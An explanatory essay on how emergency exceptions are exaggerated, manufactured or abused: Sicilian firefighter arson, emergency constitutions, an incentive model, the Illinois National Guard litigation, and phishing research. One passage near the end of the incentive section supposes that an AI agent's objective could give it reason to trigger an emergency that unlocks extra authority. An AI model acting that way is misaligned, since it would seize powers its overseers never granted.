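# Manufactured and exaggerated emergencies as routes to exceptional authority

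## How emergency exceptions work and how they are abused

An emergency exception is a clause or doctrine that lets an actor exceed its normal limits when stated conditions hold. An ambulance driver may pass a red light on the way to a casualty, and under most constitutions a government may suspend some rights during a war. Lawmakers write such exceptions because a limit that works in ordinary times can do great harm in an emergency, when there is no time to amend it. The exceptions also give anyone who wants the extra authority a motive to exaggerate, prolong or cause an emergency.

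Volunteer firefighting is a small-scale example of an emergency exception. In Italy, an off-duty volunteer earns nothing until the control room calls, and then receives 10 euros an hour from the state, the news agency AP reported in 2017. The control room has to send a crew based on a phone call, because the fire would spread while an inspector went to check. The *trigger* is the condition that must hold before the exception applies, here a fire in the district. The *claimant* is the person, state or AI agent that relies on the exception, here the squad. The control room decides whether to accept the claim. *Exceptional authority* means the powers an actor has only while the exception applies, which for the squad are active duty and an hourly wage. Afterwards, a reviewer with more time than the control room had can compare the call with what the crew found.

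In August 2017 the Italian state police accused a squad of 15 volunteers near Ragusa, in Sicily, of exploiting this arrangement for money. Polizia di Stato's notice of the operation, *Ragusa*, dates the conduct to between 2013 and 2015. According to Euronews (2017), the volunteers made fake calls from their own phones or asked relatives to make them. Other calls reported real fires, which the squad's leader had allegedly skipped shifts to light. ANSA's *Volunteer firefighters accused of arson in Sicily* (2017) reported that police were investigating all 15 for fraud but only some for arson. AP reported that the squad drew suspicion because it had gone out 120 times, compared with 40 for another squad, and that the fire service's command centre tipped off the authorities. The allegations were still under investigation, and police had arrested one man.

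About 90 percent of constitutions now include emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the book *State of Emergency*. The chapter reduces every such provision to six questions: what conditions justify a declaration, who may declare the emergency, who may end it, who monitors the legality of the measures, who exercises the powers, and what those powers are. By 2017 the head of state could declare an emergency under 129 of 159 emergency constitutions, up from 22 of 37 in 1950. Over the same period, the share requiring another body to approve the declaration rose from 44 to 56 percent. In many countries, the person who claims that an emergency exists can therefore still be the one who decides whether it does.

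### Three abuses and two honest errors

An *exaggerated emergency* is a real or invented problem that the claimant describes as graver or more urgent than its own evidence supports. The fake calls in Sicily are the extreme case, because there was no fire. A *manufactured emergency* is one that the claimant staged, provoked or knowingly allowed in order to gain exceptional authority, and the alleged arson is an example. A *self-serving emergency* is a real one that the claimant declares, prolongs or uses for its own ends. A crew abuses the exception in this way if it spends four hours on an hour's work at a genuine fire that it neither started nor lied about.

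Honest people can do things that look much like these abuses. A caller might mistake a bonfire for a burning barn. A volunteer might burn garden waste, call for help when the wind carries the flames into a field, and join the crew. The table lists these two cases alongside the three abuses.

| Case | Is the emergency real? | The claimant's part | Evidence that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest false alarm | No | Believed the warning | What the claimant knew at the time supports the belief; the claimant stands down when the facts come in |
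| Innocent mistake | Yes | Caused it without meaning to | The cause leads back to the claimant, but there is no sign of a plan or of a wish for the powers |
| Exaggerated emergency | In part, or not at all | Overstated it | A gap between what the claimant knew and what it told the decider |
| Manufactured emergency | Usually | Staged, provoked or knowingly allowed it to gain authority | Orders, payments or ignored warnings from before the event, plus a sign that the claimant wanted the powers |
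| Self-serving emergency | Yes | Often none in the cause | Powers with no bearing on the danger, or still in force after it has passed |

The physical scene may not show whether an emergency was faked or deliberately created. The crew finds the same empty field after a fake call as after an honest false alarm, and only the caller's knowledge differs. Arson and the garden bonfire both leave burnt ground and a trail back to a volunteer, so the difference lies in the purpose. In law, *necessity* is the plea that breaking a rule was the only way, or the less harmful way, to avert a serious danger. A *self-created necessity* is a situation of this kind that the claimant's earlier conduct helped to cause, on purpose or not, so the term covers both fires. Legal systems disagree about how much the purpose should matter. International law is strict on paper, since its *non-contribution rule* bars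 a state from pleading necessity if it contributed to the situation.

It is hard to measure how often governments abuse emergency exceptions, because the available counts don't record abuse directly. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, roughly one in seven, and found that unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. But the figure is weak evidence of how often governments manufacture emergencies, because a government can break constitutional procedure in a real crisis or follow it in one it created.

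Self-serving use of emergency powers is easier to detect in statistics. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) examined whether emergency provisions help countries cope with disasters and unexpectedly found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a natural disaster of a given severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power, but the finding is a correlation and could have other explanations. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is also a correlation, and a severe crisis could cause both the declaration and the erosion. *Pandemic Backsliding*, a brief from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy,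 draws on Lührmann and Rooney's work to identify two patterns of abuse, which are excessive measures and measures that leaders keep in place after the situation improves.

A government can use exceptional powers without formally declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five once-stable democracies that slid toward autocracy. It found that their leaders also relied on extraordinary powers that work like emergency powers, even where no law or constitution defines them as such, and presented certain measures as urgent and necessary.

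### When a false claim pays

Suppose a claimant reports an emergency that does not exist. Let G be the value of the exceptional authority to the claimant, p the chance that somebody detects the lie, and F the penalty that follows, all in the same units. Suppose too that detection costs the claimant the gain. The claimant then keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p, so the false claim pays when

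(1 − p)G > pF.

A false claim of emergency benefits the claimant on average if p, the chance of being caught, is below G/(G + F), where G is the gain from an undetected lie and F is the penalty for a detected one. With G = 10 and F = 40, the break-even value is 10/50, or 0.2. A claimant who weighs only the averages therefore does better to stay quiet once a checker catches more than one false claim in five.

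The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they would get from using the same time and resources elsewhere. In his formula, the offender keeps the proceeds even when convicted and pays the fine out of them. On the figures above, the break-even chance of detection for someone indifferent to risk is 0.25 if they keep the gain and 0.2 if it is taken back, so taking back the gain provides some deterrence by itself.

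Forfeiting the gain on detection also means that raising the chance of detection deters more than raising the penalty by the same proportion. At p = 0.1, the false claim has an expected value of 5. Doubling the penalty from 40 to 80 reduces that to 1, while doubling the chance of detection to 0.2 reduces it to zero. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that certainty deters more than severity, and showed that in his model this holds only for offenders who like risk. With forfeiture, it also holds for risk-neutral claimants.

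Rare but very heavy punishment is a poor way to save money on detecting false emergency claims, although in Becker's analysis it can reduce spending on police and courts if offenders are neutral toward risk. It suits emergency claims poorly partly because honest false alarms are so common. In the year to June 2026, fire services in England attended 77,028 false alarms from well-meaning callers and 5,546 malicious ones, according to Fire Risk Assessment Network's *Fire Statistics*. Faulty or oversensitive alarm systems and other apparatus accounted for another 178,003. A reviewer who wrongly condemned one in fourteen of the well-meaning callers would punish about as many honest people as there were hoaxers. If the penalty were very heavy, people who saw smoke would hesitate to call.

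Exceptional authority can give a government power over the bodies that detect and punish false claims of emergency. A leader who may dissolve parliament during an emergency can lower both the probability of detection (p) and the punishment (F) after making the claim. In 2017, only 15 percent of emergency provisions expressly prohibited dissolving parliament during an emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

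A better way to save on checking is to check selectively. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, modelled two parties, one of whom knows the true state of affairs, such as the size of a loss, while the other can learn it only through a costly audit. If they fix the audit rule in advance, the best contract requires an audit only when the outcome is bad, as when a policyholder files a claim. Townsend then gave an example in which auditing a random share of such reports leaves the parties better off than auditing all of them, because the threat of an audit still deters lying and the skipped audits save money. In the example with G = 10 and F = 40, inspecting slightly more than a fifth of claims at random would be enough, provided that inspections catch every lie. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, surveys models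 in which insurers use signals of fraud to decide which claims to verify. Three times the usual number of call-outs from one squad is a signal of that kind.

### Why confirming the emergency does not deter manufacture

These checks all test whether the emergency exists, so an arsonist would pass them. The inspector drives out, sees flames and approves the claim, and more inspectors would do the same. Townsend assumed that an audit reveals the state without error, but also that the state is random and so beyond the claimant's influence. He distinguished his model from others in which the outcome depends on what the agent does. If the claimant can create the emergency, an audit that correctly confirms it exists still does not show what caused it.

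Insurance theory makes a related distinction. *Beyond Moral Hazard* defines *ex ante* moral hazard as a policyholder changing the probability of a loss by altering preventive effort. *Ex post* moral hazard means changing the size of the loss after it has happened. Exaggerating an emergency resembles the *ex post* kind. Manufacturing one is an extreme case of the *ex ante* kind, in which the loss is caused intentionally rather than through carelessness.

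The incentive condition changes accordingly. Let k be the cost to the claimant of creating the emergency, including any accomplices and any danger to the claimant, and let q be the chance that an inquiry traces the cause. Inquiries into causes tend to finish late, after the crew has spent its wages or the government has used its decrees, so suppose that the claimant keeps the gain. Manufacture then pays when

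G > k + qF.

This condition does not depend on p, the chance of exposing a false report. With G = 10, F = 40 and k = 4, manufacturing an emergency benefits the claimant until q reaches 0.15. If the law could also take the gain from a claimant it catches, the threshold would fall to 0.12, which is a reason to include forfeiture in the rule even where recovery is slow.

Stricter checks on whether an emergency exists can push a claimant toward the worse abuse, manufacturing one. With the same figures and q = 0.05, manufacture is worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 to the claimant. When the chance of exposing a false report is 0.1, a fake call is worth 5, so the claimant prefers to lie. Once that chance rises above 0.12, lighting a fire is worth more than inventing one. At 0.5, the fake call would lose the claimant 15 on average, while arson would still bring in 4. A fire service that verified every call but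 never investigated how the fires began would have stopped the fake calls and left a reason to burn fields. The model doesn't show how many real claimants would switch, because it leaves out conscience, and plenty of people who would lie for an hour's pay would not commit arson for it. It also leaves most of the harm a fire does out of k, because that harm falls on neighbours.

A claimant can manufacture an emergency with almost no effort by seeing a danger coming and letting it arrive, which leaves no order or payment for an investigator to find. Provoking a crisis with a foreign state, by contrast, takes many people, and the inquiry needs access to military records, as in the South Korean case over the drones that flew over Pyongyang in 2024. In both cases, the chance of detection depends on which records survive and who may read them. Researchers say an artificial agent has a *control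 incentive* when its objective gives it a reason to influence a particular variable. A trigger that unlocks extra authority can be such a variable.

### Four questions for the judge of a claim

Anyone who has to rule on a claim of emergency, whether at a control room desk or in a court, faces four questions:

1. **Is it real?** The danger has to exist, and to be as grave as the claimant makes out. An answer here deals with invention and exaggeration, and goes no further.
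2. **Is there time to check?** Delay costs something different in each case. Where an hour's delay does little harm, the check can come before the authority. Where it does not, the decider has to act on the claim and preserve the evidence for a later check.
3. **Who caused it?** Only this inquiry raises q, and it has to separate purpose from accident.
4. **What follows if the claimant did?** Refusing the authority outright is often the wrong answer, because the danger remains. Somebody still has to put out a fire that a firefighter lit, and the nearest crew may be the one that lit it. The control room can send that crew and withhold the pay.

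## Testing whether an emergency is as serious as its claimant says

An exaggerated emergency usually has some truth in it, and the reviewer has to work out how much. Most of the evidence comes from people who want exceptional authority or people who want to deny it to them. In October 2025, April Perry, a federal district judge in Chicago, had less than five days to weigh such evidence after Illinois sued to keep President Trump from deploying soldiers in the state. Her ruling in *Illinois v. Trump* (2025) is a useful model because she set out her evidence piece by piece and a Supreme Court justice later attacked her reasoning in detail.

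The soldiers belonged to the National Guard, a military force that state governors normally command. A federal statute, section 12406 of Title 10, lets the president take command of Guard members if there is an invasion or the danger of one, if there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or if the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

In early September 2025 the federal government told police in Broadview, a village of about 8,000 people west of Chicago, that 250 to 300 extra border agents were coming to Illinois for an immigration campaign. Protests then grew outside the Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) processing centre in the village. On 26 September the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, asked for about 100 military personnel, writing that violent groups aligned with domestic terrorist organisations had mounted a "coordinated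 assault" on federal facilities. On 4 October the President repeated that phrase in a memorandum and determined that the violence was impeding the execution of federal law and that the regular forces were not sufficient. The administration called up at least 300 Illinois Guard members that day and up to 400 from Texas the next.

The federal government claimed that there was violence, that somebody was coordinating it, that it kept federal officers from enforcing the law, and that the forces already there could not cope. Perry accepted the first claim, and did not doubt that people had committed vandalism and civil disobedience and had assaulted agents, but she found the other three unsupported.

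### The evidence against the claim

Crowd size was the easiest thing to check, because local and state police had kept cameras on the site since mid-September. Broadview police said crowds were typically under 50 people and never exceeded 200, although the government suggested that one may have reached 300. On 3 October, the day of the largest protest in the judge's account, about 100 state and local officers controlled the scene and made around five arrests. On 4 October, when the President signed his memorandum, about 30 protesters came. Homeland Security's own representative at the centre reported that local police arrived within ten minutes and that federal officers did not have to step in. Crowd size alone could not show how serious the threat was, because thirty people can still do serious harm.

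As evidence of coordination, federal officials described incidents across the county going back to June. Perry found nothing that tied them to a common organisation, group or conspiracy, though she allowed that the people who boxed in an immigration vehicle must have coordinated with one another. The claim of coordination was therefore accurate for some single incidents but unsupported for the campaign the memorandum described.

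Records partly settled whether protesters had kept ICE from doing its job. The centre had stayed open, and Broadview police knew of no occasion when protesters had stopped an ICE vehicle from entering or leaving. Immigration arrests and deportations were well above the previous year's. When the government appealed *Illinois v. Trump* to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, the court cited a press release in which Homeland Security said the protests had not slowed ICE down. The department issued it on 26 September, the day it asked for troops. Press offices have reasons to boast, so the release is weak evidence of how ICE was coping, but it does show that the department gave two audiences different accounts on the same day.

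State and local police told the court that they could keep order, and federal officials said the police could not. Both sides gave their accounts almost entirely in declarations, which are written statements made under penalty of perjury. The witnesses on both sides had a stake in the deployment, since the federal officials' superiors wanted the troops and the state police worked for one of the plaintiffs. Perry looked for evidence from people with no such stake.

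She found some in the decisions of grand juries, the panels of citizens who decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to bring a serious charge. Two federal declarations cited the arrests of people who had allegedly carried weapons and assaulted agents at a protest on 27 September, but neither mentioned that grand juries had refused to indict at least three of them. Prosecutors seldom fail at this stage because they need only show probable cause, so the refusals were strong evidence about those three arrests. They had no bearing on the dozens of other incidents in the declarations.

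Two rulings by other judges in the same district carried less weight. One judge had found that ICE broke a court-approved agreement limiting arrests without a warrant, after its principal legal adviser emailed all staff that the agreement had ended. Another had temporarily restricted how federal agents treated protesters and journalists, because the agents had probably violated their right to free speech and used excessive force against them. Both rulings concern whether agents acted lawfully, which bears only indirectly on whether officials described the protests accurately.

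Homeland Security's emails were stronger evidence. On the night of Sunday 5 October, an official wrote to the state police that things had been "great thus far this weekend" and credited them with making the difference. The administration had called up the Illinois and Texas troops that weekend. Perry noted that the department's informal emails fitted the state police's account better than the department's sworn declarations did. The emails come close to showing that the department knew the danger was smaller than it claimed. But a message thanking a partner agency may be partly politeness, and the ruling doesn't connect the official who wrote it with the President's memorandum.

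Perry concluded that the federal officials' perceptions were not reliable. She wrote that they tended to equate protest with riot, and their lists of incidents included lawful conduct such as using bullhorns. She also thought their expectations had influenced what they saw. A border official had warned Broadview police on 27 September that things were "going to be a shitshow", and she reasoned that officers who expect one are more likely to experience one. A third declaration wrongly stated that a federal agency had asked for Guard members to protect the courthouse. Its author corrected it and said the error was not wilful.

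She did not find that anyone had lied, although she saw a "potential lack of candor" in the silence about the grand juries. Her findings would fit officials who deliberately inflated the danger or sincerely overestimated it. She did not need to decide which, because the trigger depends on what was happening in Illinois, not on what officials believed. She also left undecided Illinois's argument that the President's real motive was hostility to its elected leaders. A reviewer can often reject an exaggerated claim without proving bad faith, which is much harder to establish in a few days.

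Perry also thought the federal government had helped cause the unrest. She wrote that sending in the Guard would "only add fuel to the fire that Defendants themselves started". On 12 September, between 80 and 100 protesters were singing and chanting outside the centre when 20 to 30 masked agents in camouflage approached it. Broadview police thought this changed the crowd's mood. People grew louder and pressed closer, then calmed down once the agents had gone inside. The police also said that ICE regularly used tear gas or pepper balls in the following weeks, sometimes on groups as small as ten.

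The remark about the fire had no effect on whether the trigger was met. It appears in the part of the ruling about the harm a deployment would cause Illinois. Section 12406 applies when there is a rebellion or an inability to execute the laws, and it does not mention who caused either. On its text, a president who had provoked a real rebellion could still call up the Guard. Proving deliberate provocation takes a different kind of inquiry.

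### The government's account

Justice Samuel Alito gave the fullest statement of the government's side when the case reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). Drawing on the federal declarations, he described hundreds of rioters who gathered elsewhere and arrived at Broadview in vans with shields, gas masks and padding. By his account, several had loaded guns, and the rioters threw rocks and bottles, tried to grab officers' weapons and slashed tyres. By early October more than 30 federal officers had been injured, and several had gone to hospital. On 4 October ten civilian vehicles boxed in a Border Patrol vehicle on a public road, and two of them rammed it. Alito also wrote that people had followed officers home and posted their addresses online, and that criminal groups had offered bounties for killing or kidnapping them.

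Alito also disputed the evidence about local police. When officers reported the ramming, Chicago police wrote in an internal message that no units would respond. On 13 September, he wrote, ICE called the Broadview police three times for help and nobody came. The state's witnesses had testified mainly about what their forces were able to do, which left open whether they were willing to help.

Alito objected that Perry never established whether the federal officials knew about the grand jury refusals when they signed their declarations. The dates partly support him. The government filed its evidence late on 8 October. A grand jury had refused to indict two of the three people, a married couple, on 7 October, and the charges against the third ended on 9 October, after the filing. The officials had about a day at most to learn that the couple had not been indicted, and the ruling contains no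 finding that they did. The refusals are still good evidence that those arrests were weak examples of violence, but not that the officials hid something. Alito added that the judge who restricted the agents' treatment of protesters had made no finding on the officials' credibility.

He also objected more broadly that Illinois had the burden of proof and that much of the violence in the federal declarations was undisputed. Even if two officials had left out something important, he argued, a judge should not have dismissed everything else they reported. That is a fair warning against treating credibility as all or nothing. Yet the undisputed incidents mainly show that there was violence, which Perry had accepted. They are weaker evidence that ICE could not do its job, and the arrest and deportation figures suggested that it could. Alito answered that the agencies had moved staff from enforcement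 to guarding officers and buildings, so enforcement suffered even while the totals rose. Figures for how many officers ICE had moved, and for how long, would have tested that argument better than a count of protesters.

Cross-examining witnesses might have settled some of these points. When Perry scheduled the hearing, she told the parties they could ask for an evidentiary hearing instead, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Trump*. The hearing on 9 October was limited to legal argument, and she ruled the same day with about 500 pages of written material before her. Her provisional order lasted 14 days. She reasoned that a short ban would do the government little harm, since it could still send as many civilian officers as it liked. A short, renewable order limits the damage if a hurried judge gets the facts wrong.

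### How the case ended

On 16 October the Seventh Circuit held that Perry's findings were not clearly wrong. It let the federal government keep command of the Guard members but continued to bar it from deploying them. On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to lift the bar, with three of the nine justices dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the President announced eight days later that he was giving up efforts to deploy the Guard over state objections in Illinois, California and Oregon. Meisel (2026) reported in *Judge dismisses National Guard mobilization suit after Trump's loss at Supreme Court* that only a small part of the 500-strong force had been active, for a single day. The last troops left the area by mid-January.

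Perry dismissed the case on 20 April 2026 because the deployment orders had expired. Illinois had asked her to keep it open, citing a post in which the President promised to return "when crime begins to soar again". She replied that the deployment was not supposed to have been about crime control. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Dismisses Illinois Suit Over National Guard Mobilization* (2026), she said any new deployment would presumably need a new order, which the state could challenge in a new suit. NPR Illinois (2026) reported that she also warned that the legal system still had "fail safes" if the administration turned out to have made misrepresentations.

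All the rulings on the facts were therefore preliminary. No court finally decided whether the administration had exaggerated the danger, and none imposed a penalty. The administration lost the use of the troops, which is the gain G in the earlier model of false claims, but it suffered little that would count as the penalty F beyond legal costs and embarrassment. If F is zero, a knowingly false claim is worth trying under that model whenever it has any chance of success. Early review can keep a claimant from using exceptional authority, but it does little to deter the next claim if the claimant risks only losing the case.

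### Ruling on the law instead of the facts

The Supreme Court settled the dispute over the Guard without deciding what had happened in Broadview. In late October 2025 it asked the parties what the statute meant by "regular forces". Marty Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown University, had raised the point in a brief, Howe explained in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to deploy National Guard in Illinois*. If the term means civilian officers, whether the statute applies depends on how well ICE and other agencies were coping, a question on which Perry and Alito disagreed. If it means the professional military, most of the evidence about how those agencies were coping becomes irrelevant.

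The Supreme Court majority concluded that the words probably mean the military. On that reading, the trigger requires that the president be unable to execute the laws even with the army, and the majority reasoned that this condition makes sense only where the army could lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army for that purpose unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The government named no statute that did. It relied instead on the president's inherent power to protect federal staff and property, while also maintaining that protecting them does not count as executing the laws. The majority replied that, if so, it was hard to see how protection could satisfy a trigger based on being unable to execute the laws. The majority expressly left open whether courts may review a president's factual findings at all.

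A court that decides on the law doesn't have to choose between rival witnesses, and its answer applies to later cases. But such a ruling can also block exceptional authority in a real emergency. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning, imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the local police outnumbered and the army unable to arrive in time. On his reading of the majority's opinion, the president presumably could not call up the Guard under this trigger even then. He also thought the decision might lead presidents to use the regular army more, because their claimed power to use it to protect federal property doesn't depend on section 12406.

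Two months later the Supreme Court took the same approach in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), with much more money at stake. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president economic powers once he declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. President Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs arriving from Canada, Mexico and China, and another over "large and persistent" trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs, which at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods.

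The Supreme Court ended the tariffs without testing how serious either declared emergency was. Someone testing the facts might have asked how a trade deficit that had persisted for years could be unusual. The court instead ruled on the wording of the statute, deciding by six votes to three that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to set tariffs. Its main reason was that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly and with limits when it means to grant them. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. They saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes.

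### How far to trust the executive

In the Illinois case, the government mainly argued that courts should not decide whether a trigger for calling up the Guard has been met. If they did, it wanted them to uphold the president's judgement whenever it had any plausible basis, Howe reported. The government relied on *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 case about a militiaman who had refused President Madison's call to serve in the War of 1812. The Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an invasion is imminent. It reasoned that soldiers have to obey promptly, and that a defence would collapse if each of them could first dispute the need for it.

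Courts also have good modern reasons to defer. The executive has intelligence and staff that a court lacks, and it may have to act before the evidence is complete. Judges also lack experience in assessing security threats, and officers may die if a judge wrongly blocks protection. Alito argued that even if *Martin* does not bind courts today, a single trial judge should give a president's determination at least some weight.

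Both lower courts in *Illinois v. Trump* agreed that the president deserved deference on the facts, but neither treated his assessment as final. Perry noted that Section 12406 applies "whenever" its conditions exist, not whenever the president determines that they do. She interpreted those conditions herself and then asked whether the government had offered some facts that reasonably supported its account. Alito objected that in practice she had given no deference. Once she had decided not to believe the federal declarations, there was little left to defer to, so the outcome depended almost entirely on her judgement of credibility.

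Courts that defer in this way do not always reach the same result. In a case from California, another appeals court accepted that unrest had significantly impeded federal officers and let the President's call-up of the Guard stand. In Portland, Oregon, Judge Karin Immergut found that protests had been violent in June 2025 but had soon died down and been mostly peaceful since. She ruled in November that, even with great deference, the President had no lawful basis for calling up the Guard. The Portland claim had been closer to the truth in June than it was by the time it came to court, and a reviewer who asks only whether there was violence will miss an exaggeration about when it happened.

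How far a reviewer defers to a claimant should depend on how much more the claimant knows. A government knows far more than a judge about a foreign army or a secret plot, so a judge who overrules it is mostly guessing. That advantage also makes exaggeration easier, because nobody else can contradict the claim. In Broadview, by contrast, the alleged danger was on a public street under police cameras, and several other bodies had watched the same events. The Seventh Circuit quoted a 1932 decision that allowed a governor a "permitted range of honest judgment" in calling out troops. A reviewer can grant that range and still ask for the reports the official had at the time. Comparing them with the public claim would show whether the judgement was honest, even if the reviewer could not verify the threat itself.

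### Matching the power to the ordinary law

Elena Chachko, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes *authority-matching*, a way to restrain dubious emergency claims without requiring judges to assess the danger. She summarised it in *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. When the executive uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, the court should ask whether a narrower statute normally governs the same subject. If one does, the court should presume strongly that Congress did not mean the emergency statute to bypass it.

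Tariffs are the clearest example. Congress has passed several tariff statutes with set procedures, caps and time limits, but the 1977 emergency act has none of these for tariffs. A president who could set tariffs under the emergency act would have no reason to use those statutes. Chachko applies the same reasoning to the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law that the administration used to deport alleged gang members, since ordinary immigration law covers deportation in peacetime. She also applies it to President Biden's student debt relief programme, so the rule would not favour one party.

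She prefers her authority-matching test to the major questions doctrine, which she thinks suits emergencies badly. Almost any serious response to a crisis has great economic or political significance, so the doctrine would apply nearly every time. It would then require clear authorisation, which Congress often cannot write for dangers it has not foreseen. Her test leaves the broad power available where Congress has made no specific provision.

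Authority-matching removes part of the motive for exaggerating, because declaring an emergency no longer lets a president escape the limits in the ordinary statute. It has no effect when the claimant uses an emergency power for its usual purpose but overstates the danger. A president who calls up soldiers against an invented rebellion is using the power for the purpose Congress intended, and only checking the facts would expose the claim. Authority-matching could also do harm in a real emergency if the ordinary statute were too slow. A drafter could reduce that risk by adding an expedited procedure to it.

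### Emergencies that stay in force for decades

An emergency that was serious when a government declared it may not be serious years later, and in the United States very little forces anyone to check. Chachko writes that about 150 statutory provisions give the executive emergency powers, many of which take effect when the president declares an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a declaration by its own vote, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held in another case that Congress cannot override the executive this way without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress removed the unlawful procedure and left the powers in place. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Attempts to end the emergencies behind the border wall and some of the tariffs failed.

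Chachko counts 54 declared national emergencies in force, up from 30 in 2013. Many have lasted for decades, including the one concerning Iran. Before 2010, nearly all declared emergencies concerned foreign matters such as terrorism, weapons proliferation and hostile states. But in the past fifteen years, presidents have declared 16 that were wholly or partly about domestic concerns such as immigration, supply chains and law enforcement, 13 of them in the past five years.

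An emergency that has lasted for decades may still be as serious as claimed, because relations with a hostile state can stay dangerous for forty years. But the argument that there is no time to change the ordinary law weakens with every year in which Congress could have acted. A lasting danger may well justify strong powers, which Congress can grant through an ordinary statute. A reviewer of an old emergency should therefore ask whether the danger remains and why the claimant still needs an exception. The table shows how the methods described above deal with different kinds of exaggeration.

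| Method | What the reviewer decides | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the facts, as Perry did | Whether the danger was as grave as the claimant stated | Inflated or outdated accounts of a danger that others can observe | Claims that rest on secret evidence |
| Interpreting the trigger or the power, as the Supreme Court did | Whether the law allows this power in this situation | Powers that the law does not grant | False claims that fit the law's wording |
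| Authority-matching | Whether a narrower law normally governs the subject | Emergencies that serve to avoid ordinary limits | Invented dangers in areas with no narrower law |
| Periodic renewal by another body | Whether the exception is still needed | Emergencies that outlast their cause | Short emergencies that end before the first review |

The harm done by long or repeated emergencies is hard to measure across countries. Lührmann and Rooney found a link between states of emergency and democratic erosion, but the erosion may lead to the declaration, since a leader who has already begun to weaken the courts and the press has a reason to declare an emergency. Both could happen in the same country, with early erosion making a declaration easier and the new powers then speeding up the decline. The order of events can help distinguish these explanations. If courts and the press were already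 losing their independence before the declaration, the emergency cannot have started the decline. Researchers can then test whether the decline went faster afterwards than in similar countries that declared no emergency.

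## Testing an urgent demand when there is little time to check

Judge Perry had less than five days to test the government's account of Broadview. A finance clerk may have an hour to judge an urgent demand, and a phone company's night staff may have minutes. Fraudsters exploit this lack of time through *social engineering*, which means manipulating people into handing over money, information or access. The emergency is usually invented, so one phone call to the right person would often expose it, and fraudsters put much of their effort into preventing that call.

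### How false urgency works

In September 2026 the FBI warned about criminals who pose as police officers or federal agents and threaten people with arrest unless they pay (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers impersonate cops, use arrest threats to extort victims*). The threat combines an authority figure with a deadline. Many fraudsters also give a reason for secrecy and ask the victim to skip the usual check.

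Someone who would question a stranger's demand for money may assume that a police officer is entitled to make it, and may fear that questioning it will make things worse. A deadline draws attention to the threatened loss and makes the delay from checking seem risky. Secrecy keeps the target from consulting a colleague or relative who might spot the fraud, and a plausible reason for it, such as a confidential takeover, makes silence feel like part of the job. The request to skip the check tends to come last, when the target has already accepted a story that makes breaking procedure look sensible.

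All of these features also occur in genuine emergencies. Detectives looking for a kidnapped child are in a hurry, have real authority and may need confidentiality. The features are therefore a reason to check a demand but poor grounds for rejecting it.

A fraudster can also fake the evidence that someone uses to check a demand. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but dropped the suspicion after joining a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. The fraudsters had faked all of them with AI. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million and discovered the deception only after contacting head office.

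### What phishing experiments show

*Phishing* means sending messages that trick people into clicking harmful links or revealing passwords. Researchers know more about phishing than about most kinds of false urgency because they can send harmless imitations and count the clicks.

One of the largest studies appears in a table of field experiments in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026). Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a large public organisation in the UK. They coded each email for authority and urgency cues, and found that authority cues made employees more likely to click. Because there were only nine emails, and those that differed in urgency also differed in subject and wording, the study cannot isolate the effect of a deadline with much confidence.

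Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018), in *Phishing in an Academic Community*, sent university students in Maryland phishing messages that claimed to bill them, offered them a prize or threatened to cancel their accounts. Students with cybersecurity training were less susceptible. To the researchers' surprise, students who said they understood what phishing was were more susceptible than students who knew nothing about it. These correlations don't show that knowledge makes people careless, but they give little support to the idea that knowing about the danger keeps people safe.

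Alarm may not be the most effective way to deceive people. In another experiment in the same table, researchers tried out their messages on 241 people and then sent mock phishing emails to 474 students. The messages varied in how pleasant and arousing they were and how much certainty they conveyed. Pleasant messages that left the reader uncertain could raise susceptibility, and an unexplained prize fits that description better than a threat of arrest.

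*Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) measured participants' physiological stress and found no significant correlation with how often they fell for phishing. It also had eye-tracking data for 78 participants. On the email that was easiest to detect, people who fell for it had not spent significantly less time reading it. A study with about 78 participants can reliably detect only a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more, so this one could easily have missed a smaller effect. Physiological stress is also only a rough stand-in for a deadline.

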